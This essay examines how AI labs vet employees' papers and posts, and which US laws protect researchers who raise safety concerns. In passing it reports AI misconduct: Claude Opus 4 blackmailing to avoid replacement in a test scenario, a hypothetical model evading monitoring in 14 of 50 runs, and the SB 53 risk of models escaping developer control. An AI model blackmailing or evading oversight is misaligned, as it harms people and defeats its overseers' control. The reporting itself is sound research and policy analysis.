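Dean's objections don't show whether Google would have blocked a flattering paper with the same gaps. A conference reviewer might raise similar objections, but the usual remedy for missing references is to add them. It also seems odd to enforce a standard of scholarship through an anonymous document when the conference had its own reviewers. In Google's favour, the paper would have carried its name, and a company may fairly want such work to mention what its engineers have done about a problem.

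*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* came out in March 2021 with four listed authors. According to a note in the paper, seven people had done the work, and some of them had removed their names because their employer required it. Google could keep its employees' names off the paper, but it would have had trouble stopping publication, because the outside authors had their own rights in the paper and it mostly discussed published research. Google could have suppressed an experiment on one of its unreleased models much more easily.

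Reuters found at least three other cases that year in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One case involved a paper on recommendation systems, such as the one that picks videos on YouTube. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. A draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarization. The published version said that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and the authors had removed every reference to Google products. It also didn't credit the Google researchers, though Reuters couldn't determine why.

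Researchers softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes in a second paper at the reviewers' request, according to one source. A third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Google published it after more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, but without a passage on how such reproduction might break copyright or European privacy law.

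Mitchell told Reuters that if researchers couldn't publish appropriate work for reasons unrelated to good peer review, "we're getting into a serious problem of censorship". Google declined to comment on the report. Dean had said that month that Google supported research on AI ethics and was improving its review process, and that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. That number makes a general ban on the subject implausible, but we can't tell from it how many of the papers had passages removed during review. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

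### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) says the scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, including a requirement for several approvals. Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months for publication.

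Much of this is ordinary commercial secrecy, but Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind also held back work in which Google's own models performed worse. Publishing such results would give customers useful information while revealing little to competitors about how to build a model. The same researchers said that DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Publishing that work might have benefited Google, but it may have feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing weaknesses in Google's models.

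DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research. In August 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline had coincided with the tighter publication rules, and his researchers thought the rules might have made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to do research.

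Some researchers may have left DeepMind over publication review, but the departure figures are poor evidence of it. Staff told Nolan about larger pay offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Of those who left in the past year, 60 percent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, whereas someone whose main complaint was publication review would more likely go to a university or a nonprofit.

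### Complaints from people who left OpenAI

In an August 2024 interview, Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He also said that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. An OpenAI spokesperson replied in general terms that "rigorous debate" about AI's risks was crucial. Kokotajlo had recently worked there and followed the subject closely, but his remarks are hard to check because he gave no example of a blocked paper.

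Miles Brundage's account is milder, which makes it more persuasive. He had spent over six years at OpenAI and was advising its executives on the company's readiness for AGI when he announced his departure in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he explained that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He thought some constraints were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy, but for him the constraints had "become too much".

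Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, made Brundage's complaint sound harsher than it did in his own post, reporting him as saying that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in published research. In the post, Brundage complained about the amount of review but didn't accuse OpenAI of forbidding any particular conclusion. He also gave other reasons for leaving, including a wish to be less biased, and couldn't say which mattered most. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. He was still an employee that week and thanked Altman for comments on a draft, so OpenAI evidently tolerated at least that much criticism from a departing employee. The company offered to fund his later work, but he hadn't decided whether to accept because the money might compromise his independence or appear to.

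Company leaders can also put pressure on an author outside formal review. Meyer recalls that Altman berated Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, over a safety paper she had co-written that implicitly criticised the company. Toner worked at a university research centre and didn't need OpenAI's approval to publish.

The next dispute was about economic research. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025 and wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Wired reported the message in December, along with claims by unnamed sources that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on economic harms such as job losses. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises the report and adds that at least one other member of the team had left.

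OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded the economic team's work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI shouldn't avoid hard subjects. But he argued that people expected the company "to take agency for the outcomes" because it was putting AI into the world. His argument could be a call to solve problems as well as describe them, or a reason not to publish a problem until the company has a solution. Waiting for a solution would delay findings that governments might want early.

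Who the team reports to also matters. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whose job includes defending OpenAI's reputation, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Under Chatterji, the team published a finding that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That could well be true, and nobody has produced a contrary study that OpenAI buried. Still, it is unwise to have economists report to the person who would have to handle any bad press their findings caused. Cunningham, whose earlier work at OpenAI included research on how people use ChatGPT, now works on measuring AI capabilities at METR, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*.

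OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 over how they handled information, and it has not linked the dismissals to any paper. The dismissals could still affect what staff submit for review. Jasmine Wang, one of the three, warned in a post quoted by Forlini that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". A researcher who believes that will probably choose a safer topic, so reviewers will not see the paper she would otherwise have written.

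### Whether review makes AI look safer than it is

Critics can argue more broadly from these cases that publication review could mislead officials and other readers, who treat labs' papers as evidence of how risky AI is. If reviewers block or soften unfavourable results, the published papers will make AI look safer than it is.

Suppose a lab runs 20 studies of a model, and ten of them find a serious problem. The lab publishes all the reassuring studies and half of the worrying ones. Outsiders see 15 studies, a third of which report a problem, although the true share is half. A reader who knew that the lab had withheld half of the worrying studies could double the five published ones to work out the true share, but in practice nobody outside the lab knows that fraction.

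Many readers are suspicious of what labs publish. Brundage thought people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake, but complained that warnings about the speed of AI progress are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". This suspicion keeps readers from believing too much, but it doesn't help them find out what the labs left out.

Labs do publish some results that reflect badly on them, so the claim that they filter out bad results is only partly true. The best evidence comes from system cards, the documents that labs publish about a model's tests and risks. In April 2025, OpenAI reported in its card for o3 that the model gave false answers to 33 percent of questions in a test about people, about twice the rate of an earlier model, o1. The next month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs of one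 fictional scenario, in which a company was about to replace it. OpenAI also published GDPval, a test of AI on tasks from 44 occupations, even though an Anthropic model did best.

More recent examples also show that OpenAI does not hide everything unflattering. It brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published what it found. Korbak and colleagues quote Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying publicly that the ability to monitor models' reasoning is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". On October 29, 2026, four weeks after news of the dismissals, OpenAI published an account of how it detects misaligned behaviour in its models.

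Most of these disclosures, though, describe how a model behaved in a test or an incident. The disputed passages mostly concerned other subjects, such as legal exposure, faults in a named product, lost jobs or how a company's models compare with a rival's, so companies probably filter those subjects more heavily. System cards may give readers a reasonable idea of how often a model deceives its testers, but a much poorer one of how it will affect employment or whether it breaks privacy law.

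Filtering could also make AI look more dangerous. eWeek reports that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. If Sacks was right, a lab with a reputation for caution could gain from publishing its most frightening results, and its papers would exaggerate the danger. Readers can't settle this from the published papers either, because the dispute is about what the companies leave out.

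Labs could make the question much easier to answer by each publishing, once a year, the number of papers they refused, delayed or asked authors to change, with the reason for each decision and whether the results were favourable to the company. This would not reveal training methods. It would miss papers that researchers were afraid to write, but labs could catch some of those by announcing safety tests before running them, so that outsiders could notice if the results were not published.

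## Personal blogs, social media and outside activities

Labs rely on codes of conduct, social media guidelines and conflict-of-interest policies to govern what staff write at home, which they don't normally review as they do research papers. A conflict of interest arises when an employee's private interests could clash with the company's. Companies often treat side jobs, board seats and even unpaid writing as possible conflicts.

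US stock exchanges require listed companies to publish a code of conduct, so anyone can read the general rules at Google, Meta and Microsoft. These codes refer staff to more detailed internal policies, which outsiders mostly can't see.

### The rules on blogs and social media

Google's code of conduct, last updated in January 2024, doesn't require approval for a personal blog. Staff may not disclose confidential information in online posts or give the impression that they speak for the company. They need to check with their manager and the communications department only before accepting a speaking engagement on Google's behalf. They are also supposed to consult two internal policies, which may be stricter, before communicating anything outside the company.

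Meta's code is more demanding. In one example from the version that Meta (2026) issued in February, an employee who wants to share their experience of the tech industry through a YouTube channel, book, blog or article should request approval through the conflict-of-interest process. Staff must also hold off on any activity that needs review until the company has decided.

In another imaginary case in Meta's code, a blogger asks to interview an employee who is well respected in online forums about AI. The employee may have to submit a request so that the company can decide whether the interview "has business value to Meta". An interview about how AI could cause a catastrophe might well fail that test. But the code doesn't require approval for the employee's forum posts, and its only instruction for social media is that staff make clear their opinions are personal. A Meta researcher could therefore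 probably post sentence (a) of the Saturday post, the one-in-ten estimate, on a social network without asking, but might need permission to start a blog about the same subject. This distinction is strange, because a post on a social network can easily reach more people than a new blog.

xAI's staff face the strictest published rule. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, as Berg (2026), in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*, reported, so its parent's code presumably now applies to them. SpaceX's *Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2026) forbids employees to discuss the company's business, information or prospects "in any blog or chat room", even under a pseudonym. The ban is in the section on confidentiality, but its wording isn't limited to confidential information. Read literally, it would cover an employee who criticised the company's published safety plan.

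The ban can't lawfully cover everything it seems to, and the code itself preserves the right to report possible violations to government agencies and employees' rights under federal labour law. Sentence (b), "My employer is being reckless", would probably still break the ban. Sentence (a) doesn't mention the company, so to apply the ban, a manager would have to argue that any forecast about AI is a discussion of xAI's business.

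Microsoft, which also trains its own AI models, has published much less. Its *Trust Code* tells staff not to speak for the company without authorisation and to send media inquiries to its public relations staff. Its Social Media Guidelines, Outside Work Policy and Public Advocacy Policy are the documents most likely to cover personal blogs, but Microsoft marks all three "internal only".

OpenAI hasn't published its rules on blogs or side projects. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) refers to employee handbooks and a "Behavior Spec", neither of which is public. The policy also lists "undisclosed activities" as an example of a conflict of interest. This implies that staff have to disclose some of what they do outside work, but the policy doesn't specify which activities or whether staff need permission for them. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) mentions a separate conflict-of-interest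 policy, which isn't public. Anthropic's social media and outside-work policies are also internal, so the evidence about both labs comes mainly from what their staff say and do.

### Boards, teaching and politics

Besides writing, a researcher who worries about AI risk may want to advise a nonprofit, teach an evening course or campaign for a bill. The published rules on these activities vary as much as the rules on blogs.

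| Company | Outside roles that staff must disclose, clear or avoid | Unpaid political advocacy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Staff tell their manager before joining any outside company's board, and avoid roles with competitors or partners that could bias their judgement | The code doesn't mention it |
| Meta | Advising, teaching, research and nonprofit boards may all need approval | Allowed outside work if kept separate from Meta; running for office may need approval |
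| Microsoft | Staff disclose conflicts of interest and get advice or approval | The public code doesn't mention it |
| SpaceX, for xAI | Staff disclose work for a customer or supplier, and work that could interfere with the job | The code doesn't mention it |
| OpenAI | Unclear, though failing to disclose an activity can be misconduct | Not public |
| Anthropic | Not public | Not public |

Under Google's code, the main question is whether an activity could lead someone to benefit themselves, their friends or family, or an associated business at Google's expense. An unpaid essay about AI risk doesn't fit that description, even if it embarrasses Google. Sitting on the advisory board of a nonprofit that tests Google's models might fit it, if Google regards the nonprofit as a business partner. Meta's list of outside activities is wider and includes serving on a nonprofit's board, whether or not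 the nonprofit does business with Meta.

Political advocacy is harder to separate from a researcher's job, since lawmakers want to hear from her partly because of where she works. Meta's code allows staff to take part in politics as private citizens, but leaves contact with officials about policy to authorized staff. In one of its examples, a policy researcher who works on fibre optics wants to meet a relative's partner, who has just joined a government agency that deals with internet providers. According to the code, talking about Meta at such a meeting could amount to lobbying, which is heavily regulated. Posting sentence (e), "Lawmakers should pass the AI safety bill now in front of them", on a blog is ordinary private politics, but calling the bill's sponsor to explain how it would affect Meta's models would be closer to lobbying.

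Executives also rely on the distinction between private politics and the job. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given money to Leading the Future, a political network that favours light regulation of AI. OpenAI staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about the company's relationship with the network. The company later said that Brockman had given in a personal capacity and that it didn't control the network. Some OpenAI employees made political donations that put them at odds with their leaders. Sneha Revanur, who campaigns for AI regulation, took this as a sign that they felt able to oppose their leaders' actions. She may be right, but employees can donate without making an argument or disclosing internal facts, so a company has less reason to object to a donation than to an essay.

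### What "views my own" does

A disclaimer such as "views my own" tells readers that an opinion is the writer's and not the company's. SpaceX requires a similar one from anyone who communicates in a public forum without authority to speak for the company, and Meta requires one on social media posts. If the Saturday post has no disclaimer, its author might have broken either company's rule just by leaving it unclear whom she speaks for.

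A disclaimer on a researcher's personal post is worth including because it gives the lab less reason to claim that she posed as a spokesperson. It is also some evidence that she wrote the post for herself and not as part of her job, which supports her claim to the copyright. It doesn't prevent dismissal, because an at-will employer can fire her without showing that she spoke for the company.

A disclaimer doesn't remove the duty to keep information confidential either, because it applies only to opinions. A researcher who posts "Views my own, but our model got around its monitoring in 14 runs out of 50" discloses the same test result as sentence (c).

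A researcher could leave her employer's name off her blog, and people at the lab would then be less likely to notice her posts. But readers would also not know that she had inside knowledge or a financial interest. The financial interest matters most when she praises the company. Microsoft requires staff who endorse its products on social media to disclose that they work there, and a safety researcher who writes that her lab is the most careful in the industry should do the same.

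### What staff expect to get in trouble for

In 2025, AI safety researchers argued online about whether lab employees should publicly call for an end to the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). Several lab employees joined the discussion. One, who works on making Anthropic's models more capable, called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and thought a global moratorium lasting decades would be better. This person regularly said such things inside Anthropic and hadn't found that it hurt them socially, but didn't expect other labs to be as tolerant. An OpenAI employee opposed a ban but thought it important that colleagues felt free to argue for one.

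A safety researcher at Google DeepMind gave the most detailed account of what might get someone fired. The researcher thought that an inflammatory remark on an obscure blog or podcast would probably go unnoticed, and that a single prominent remark might bring a warning. Someone who repeatedly went on well-known podcasts against instructions, creating bad publicity each time, could realistically be fired. The researcher wasn't sure even of that, partly because firing people is difficult in Europe.

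On this account, staff are more likely to lose permission to give interviews than to lose their jobs. Companies allow interviews with journalists and podcasters when they trust the employee not to produce an alarming headline. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast before it comes out, and hosts who want to interview other people from the same lab have a reason to agree. The researcher thought that giving an interview without permission was a much bigger offence than posting something provocative that went viral. Staff therefore choose their words carefully, and might say "self-exfiltration", for example, because "escaping the data centre" would make a more alarming headline.

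These are one employee's guesses about how large companies in general behave, and the researcher presented them as guesses. They fit the published codes, which generally regulate contact with the press more tightly than personal posts. They also suggest audience size matters a good deal, which none of the codes mention.

A critic of the labs, who had written a book arguing for a global halt, found this account disturbing. The critic worried that if researchers can talk in public only if they never say they would prefer everyone to stop, listeners will hear cheerful discussions of technical progress and conclude that the experts are comfortable with the race. The critic thought a researcher who received a warning should challenge it and, if the company insisted, consider leaving and explaining why.

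The DeepMind researcher replied that any large, cautious company would behave this way. Press officers are employed to avoid bad publicity, and their decisions reveal little about how the people in charge of safety will act. This plausibly explains the company's motives, but listeners get the same false impression whatever the reason. The researcher accepted that this was a real drawback but thought that influence inside the lab outweighed it.

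Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher known for long essays on the risk that AI systems will seek power, was more direct. When he announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, he wrote that he didn't think Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. This is close to sentence (b), though in more measured language, and it didn't stop him from taking the job. But Carlsmith had published his views for years, so Anthropic knew them when it hired him. Managers might be much more surprised if an engineer who had never written about risk published the same sentence after three years at a lab.

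### Benjamin De Kraker's ranking of Grok

The best-known dispute over a lab employee's personal post concerned the coding ability of AI models, not AI risk. In February 2025, Benjamin De Kraker, an xAI employee, posted his own ranking of models for writing code on X. He placed Grok 3, which xAI was about to release, below several OpenAI models and noted that this position was an expectation.

According to De Kraker, xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job because the company considered Grok 3's existence confidential. He thought this was absurd, since Elon Musk, who ran xAI, had already talked about Grok 3 in public. He resigned rather than delete the post.

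xAI may have minded the ranking more than the disclosure, but either way it was protecting information about a product. The case therefore can't show how xAI would treat a researcher who warned about AI risk. It does suggest that a company can react severely to a mild post. De Kraker's ranking was an opinion, but the appearance of Grok 3 in it was a fact about xAI's plans. His position resembled that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed over a planning date that he thought was already public.

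A company about to sell shares to the public has another reason to control such posts, because securities law limits how it may promote itself beforehand. In December 2025, before it owned xAI, SpaceX told its staff not to discuss its planned share offering, including topics such as its growth or valuation. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Said to Notify Employees of Quiet Period Ahead of IPO* (2025) reports that the restriction covered social media, interviews and conferences. Such restrictions are temporary and aren't aimed at warnings about risk. But a researcher who wrote that her lab's next model would be too dangerous to release would also be telling investors something about the lab's growth.

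### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a public statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and warns of "a real risk" that AI's abilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control the systems. It argues that society may need a way to gain time, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

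The statement had 1,134 signatories on the day it came out (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of its other founders. Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, also signed, as did Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon.

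*Pacing the Frontier* asks for much less than some of the coverage implied. As Stan points out, it asks for the option to slow down later. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, so ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), goes too far. In the 2025 discussion, the DeepMind researcher had doubted that even 50 lab employees would publicly tell the world to shut down every lab, including their own. *Pacing the Frontier* attracted more than 20 times that number, but for a far milder request, so it doesn't prove the researcher wrong.

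Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Sam Altman said in an interview that week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, ABC7 reports. Staff at those two companies who signed were therefore agreeing with their employers. Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond, so people there who signed took a somewhat greater risk, though senior colleagues also signed.

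The lack of known punishments for signing is almost no guide to what would happen to a lone critic. A lab that welcomed dissent would leave the signatories alone, and a lab that punished individual critics very likely would too, because it could hardly dismiss a junior engineer for signing the same text as its chief scientist.

The text also doesn't criticise any company. It blames competitive pressure, which each lab can attribute to the others, and calls for the government to act. Sentence (b) calls one employer reckless. A lab could sincerely support the statement and still want to get rid of the person who wrote sentence (b).

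The 76 personal comments published with the statement are slightly better evidence, because their writers chose their own words. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that survival depends on coordinating to slow it down. His comment, which appears beside his job title, is much stronger than the text he signed. But he, too, says that no actor is willing to stop alone, and he doesn't single out OpenAI for blame. All the comments carry a note that they are personal and don't necessarily represent any company's views.

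Collective statements may still make it easier for individuals to speak later. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. If a manager objects to a blog post in which a researcher expresses worry about AI risk, she can now point out that the company's leaders have signed something similar. This helps her only where she agrees with them. Jasmine Wang, who coined the term "pacing", was one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, though the company's stated reasons concerned how they handled information.

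A lab's tolerance for criticism would be easier to judge from how it treated an employee who, acting alone and using only public information, criticised it on a question where its leaders disagreed. Carlsmith's post is the closest example, but he published it when he was joining the company.

### The one-in-ten estimate

Sentence (a) reads, "I think there is roughly a one in ten chance that AI causes a catastrophe in my lifetime." It reveals nothing confidential and doesn't criticise the lab. A junior researcher who published it alone on a blog with 200 readers would be very unlikely to lose her job. At-will employment would still allow the lab to dismiss her unless a statute applied, such as California's protection of political activity. The figure would hardly be controversial at a lab like Anthropic, since Amodei said in September 2025 that he saw about a 25 percent chance of things going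 really badly.

Suppose the post spreads and a newspaper runs the headline "AI safety researcher sees 10 percent chance of catastrophe", with the lab's name underneath. Her post is the same, but the press office now has to answer for it. A manager might ask her to add a disclaimer or to warn the press office next time. If the DeepMind researcher's guesses are roughly right, she would probably keep her job after one such incident, but would be more likely to lose it if she then accepted several interviews after the lab had told her not to.

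If the lab's chief scientist said the same sentence on a podcast with a million listeners, few people would believe it was only a private opinion, whatever the disclaimer, and the company's lawyers would worry about how investors, regulators and courts might use it. The chief scientist would normally need to clear such an interview with the communications staff. But senior people help decide what the company says about risk and are expensive to replace, so they may have more freedom than a middle-ranking researcher as long as the chief executive broadly agrees with them. At a company whose leaders dismiss talk of catastrophe, a senior researcher who gave the same estimate would be publicly contradicting them, and would probably be in more trouble than an unknown junior colleague.

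The author would be much safer publishing the estimate in (a) by itself than in the Saturday post, where it appears beside the accusation in (b) and the test result in (c). If the lab dismissed her, it could cite the disclosure in (c), and she would have difficulty showing that her opinions were the real reason.

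## Laws that protect an employee's speech whatever the contract says

A California employer can't lawfully dismiss someone for campaigning for a bill, even under at-will employment. Several other laws override a lab's contracts and its power to dismiss, but each protects only certain people when they say certain things to certain audiences. These are the US laws that matter most to an AI researcher.

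| Law | Who it covers | What they can say | To whom | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Labor Relations Act, section 7 | Most private employees, but not supervisors or managers | Group complaints about working conditions | Anyone | The labour board can order reinstatement and back pay |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC | The SEC can fine the company |
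| Trade secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Anyone | A trade secret that bears on a suspected breach of law | An official or a lawyer, in confidence | A defence against trade secret claims |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | A suspected breach of a law or regulation | The government, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | A lawsuit for lost pay and damages, plus a penalty |
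| Labor Code, section 232.5 | Employees | Working conditions, but not trade secrets | Anyone | A lawsuit or a complaint to the state |
| Labor Code, sections 1101 and 1102 | Employees | Political activity | Anyone | A lawsuit for damages |
| SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate | A lawsuit, legal fees and early court orders |

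OpenAI's arbitration agreement would send many of these lawsuits to a private arbitrator, but it can't stop a government agency from acting.

### Group complaints

Section 7 gives employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. It can also protect a single employee if she speaks for her colleagues or tries to get them to act with her. The employee who wrote the Saturday post did neither, so section 7 probably wouldn't protect the post even if "reckless" referred to working conditions.

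Employees acting as a group can take their complaint to the public and raise political issues in it. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected employees who wanted to hand out a union newsletter that, among other things, criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The newsletter was protected because it concerned their interests as workers. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also acted as a group, but they asked for a way to slow down AI, which has little to do with their interests as workers. They would have had a stronger claim to protection if they had asked the labs to stop punishing staff who object to a launch.

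In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court held that section 7 excludes managers who make company policy, as well as supervisors. A senior researcher who writes a lab's rules on releasing models could therefore lack section 7 protection even if nobody reports to her.

Employees can also lose protection by attacking the company's product. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), technicians in a contract dispute with a television station handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty. AI researchers would run the same risk if they publicly called their lab's chatbot dangerous without explaining how the danger related to their work.

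An employee can't sue under section 7. She has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, whose lawyers decide whether to bring a case. The process can take years and get her nothing. In 2022, SpaceX dismissed several employees who had circulated an open letter criticising Elon Musk's public behaviour. The Board's lawyers filed a complaint over eight of the dismissals in January 2024, and SpaceX sued, arguing that the Board's structure was unconstitutional. A federal appeals court upheld an order pausing the case in August 2025. The Board dropped the case in early 2026, after another agency concluded that SpaceX was covered by the separate labour law for airlines and railways. SpaceX now owns xAI, though that law seems less likely to cover an AI lab than a rocket company.

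### Reports about investors and trade secrets

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits any action to impede someone from telling the agency about a possible securities law violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements alleged that they contained a similar term.

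Building a dangerous model doesn't in itself break securities law, so a researcher's safety concern must also involve investors for that law to protect her when she reports it. It would if her lab had told investors that its monitoring was reliable and she had seen the monitoring fail in 14 of 50 runs.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation and recover double back pay, but only if they reported to the SEC first. Paul Somers, a vice president at a data-centre company, reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC, and the company dismissed him soon afterwards. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that he couldn't sue under the Act, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC. A researcher who takes her worry to her manager first, as most companies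 ask, could lose her job before Dodd-Frank protects her.

The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act partly closes this gap. It protects employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, when they tell a superior about suspected fraud on shareholders. They must complain of retaliation to the Labor Department within 180 days, and their back pay isn't doubled. OpenAI's staff probably can't rely on the Act while the company remains private.

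AIWI cites research in which people who reported internally accounted for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people with a problem at work probably raise it internally first, so this figure doesn't show that going to the government is safer.

The federal trade secret statute protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can't be held liable for that disclosure under federal or state trade secret law. If a lab doesn't notify an employee of this immunity in her confidentiality agreement, it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from her. The immunity doesn't apply to a blog post or stop the lab from dismissing her, and the statute doesn't expressly address claims for breach of contract.

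### Reporting lawbreaking in California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code avoids the problem in *Digital Realty* because it protects reports to a superior as well as to the government. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a breach of a law or regulation. She can be wrong about the law, but she must believe that something breaks it, not merely that it is dangerous. The section applies even if reporting problems is part of her job, which matters for safety researchers because a lab could otherwise argue that they were only doing their jobs.

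Motive is often the hardest part of a retaliation claim to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues think almost nobody could prove that this was retaliation.

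California law makes retaliation somewhat easier to prove. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the state's Supreme Court confirmed that an employee only has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. An executive dismissed soon after raising objections could use the timing to show that they contributed, provided they included a suspected breach of law.

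An employer that retaliates also faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* calls this insufficient given that lab staff often earn medium-to-high six figures. The penalty alone is a trivial deterrent, but the employee can also claim lost pay and other damages, which could total millions of dollars for someone with unvested shares.

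### Catastrophic risks under SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects some warnings about danger even when no law has been broken. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The protection applies to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". FindLaw's January 2026 text of the Labor Code has the same definition. Someone who tests whether models can get around their monitoring almost certainly qualifies. An engineer who makes chips run faster and happens to see an alarming test result probably doesn't, though she can still report a breach of SB 53 under section 1102.5.

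A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
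- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form. It also doesn't count a fall in share prices as property damage, and it wouldn't cover a model that gradually put a million people out of work. But the employee provisions cover any general-purpose model at a company that has trained, or started training, at least one model above the Act's computing threshold, so a warning about one of the company's smaller models can qualify.

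SB 53 protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has broken the Act's other rules. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the Act for protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. They are right about reports of danger, but reports of rule-breaking don't have to meet that threshold. The Act requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who knows that her lab skipped a test it promised in its framework can report that without showing that anyone might die.

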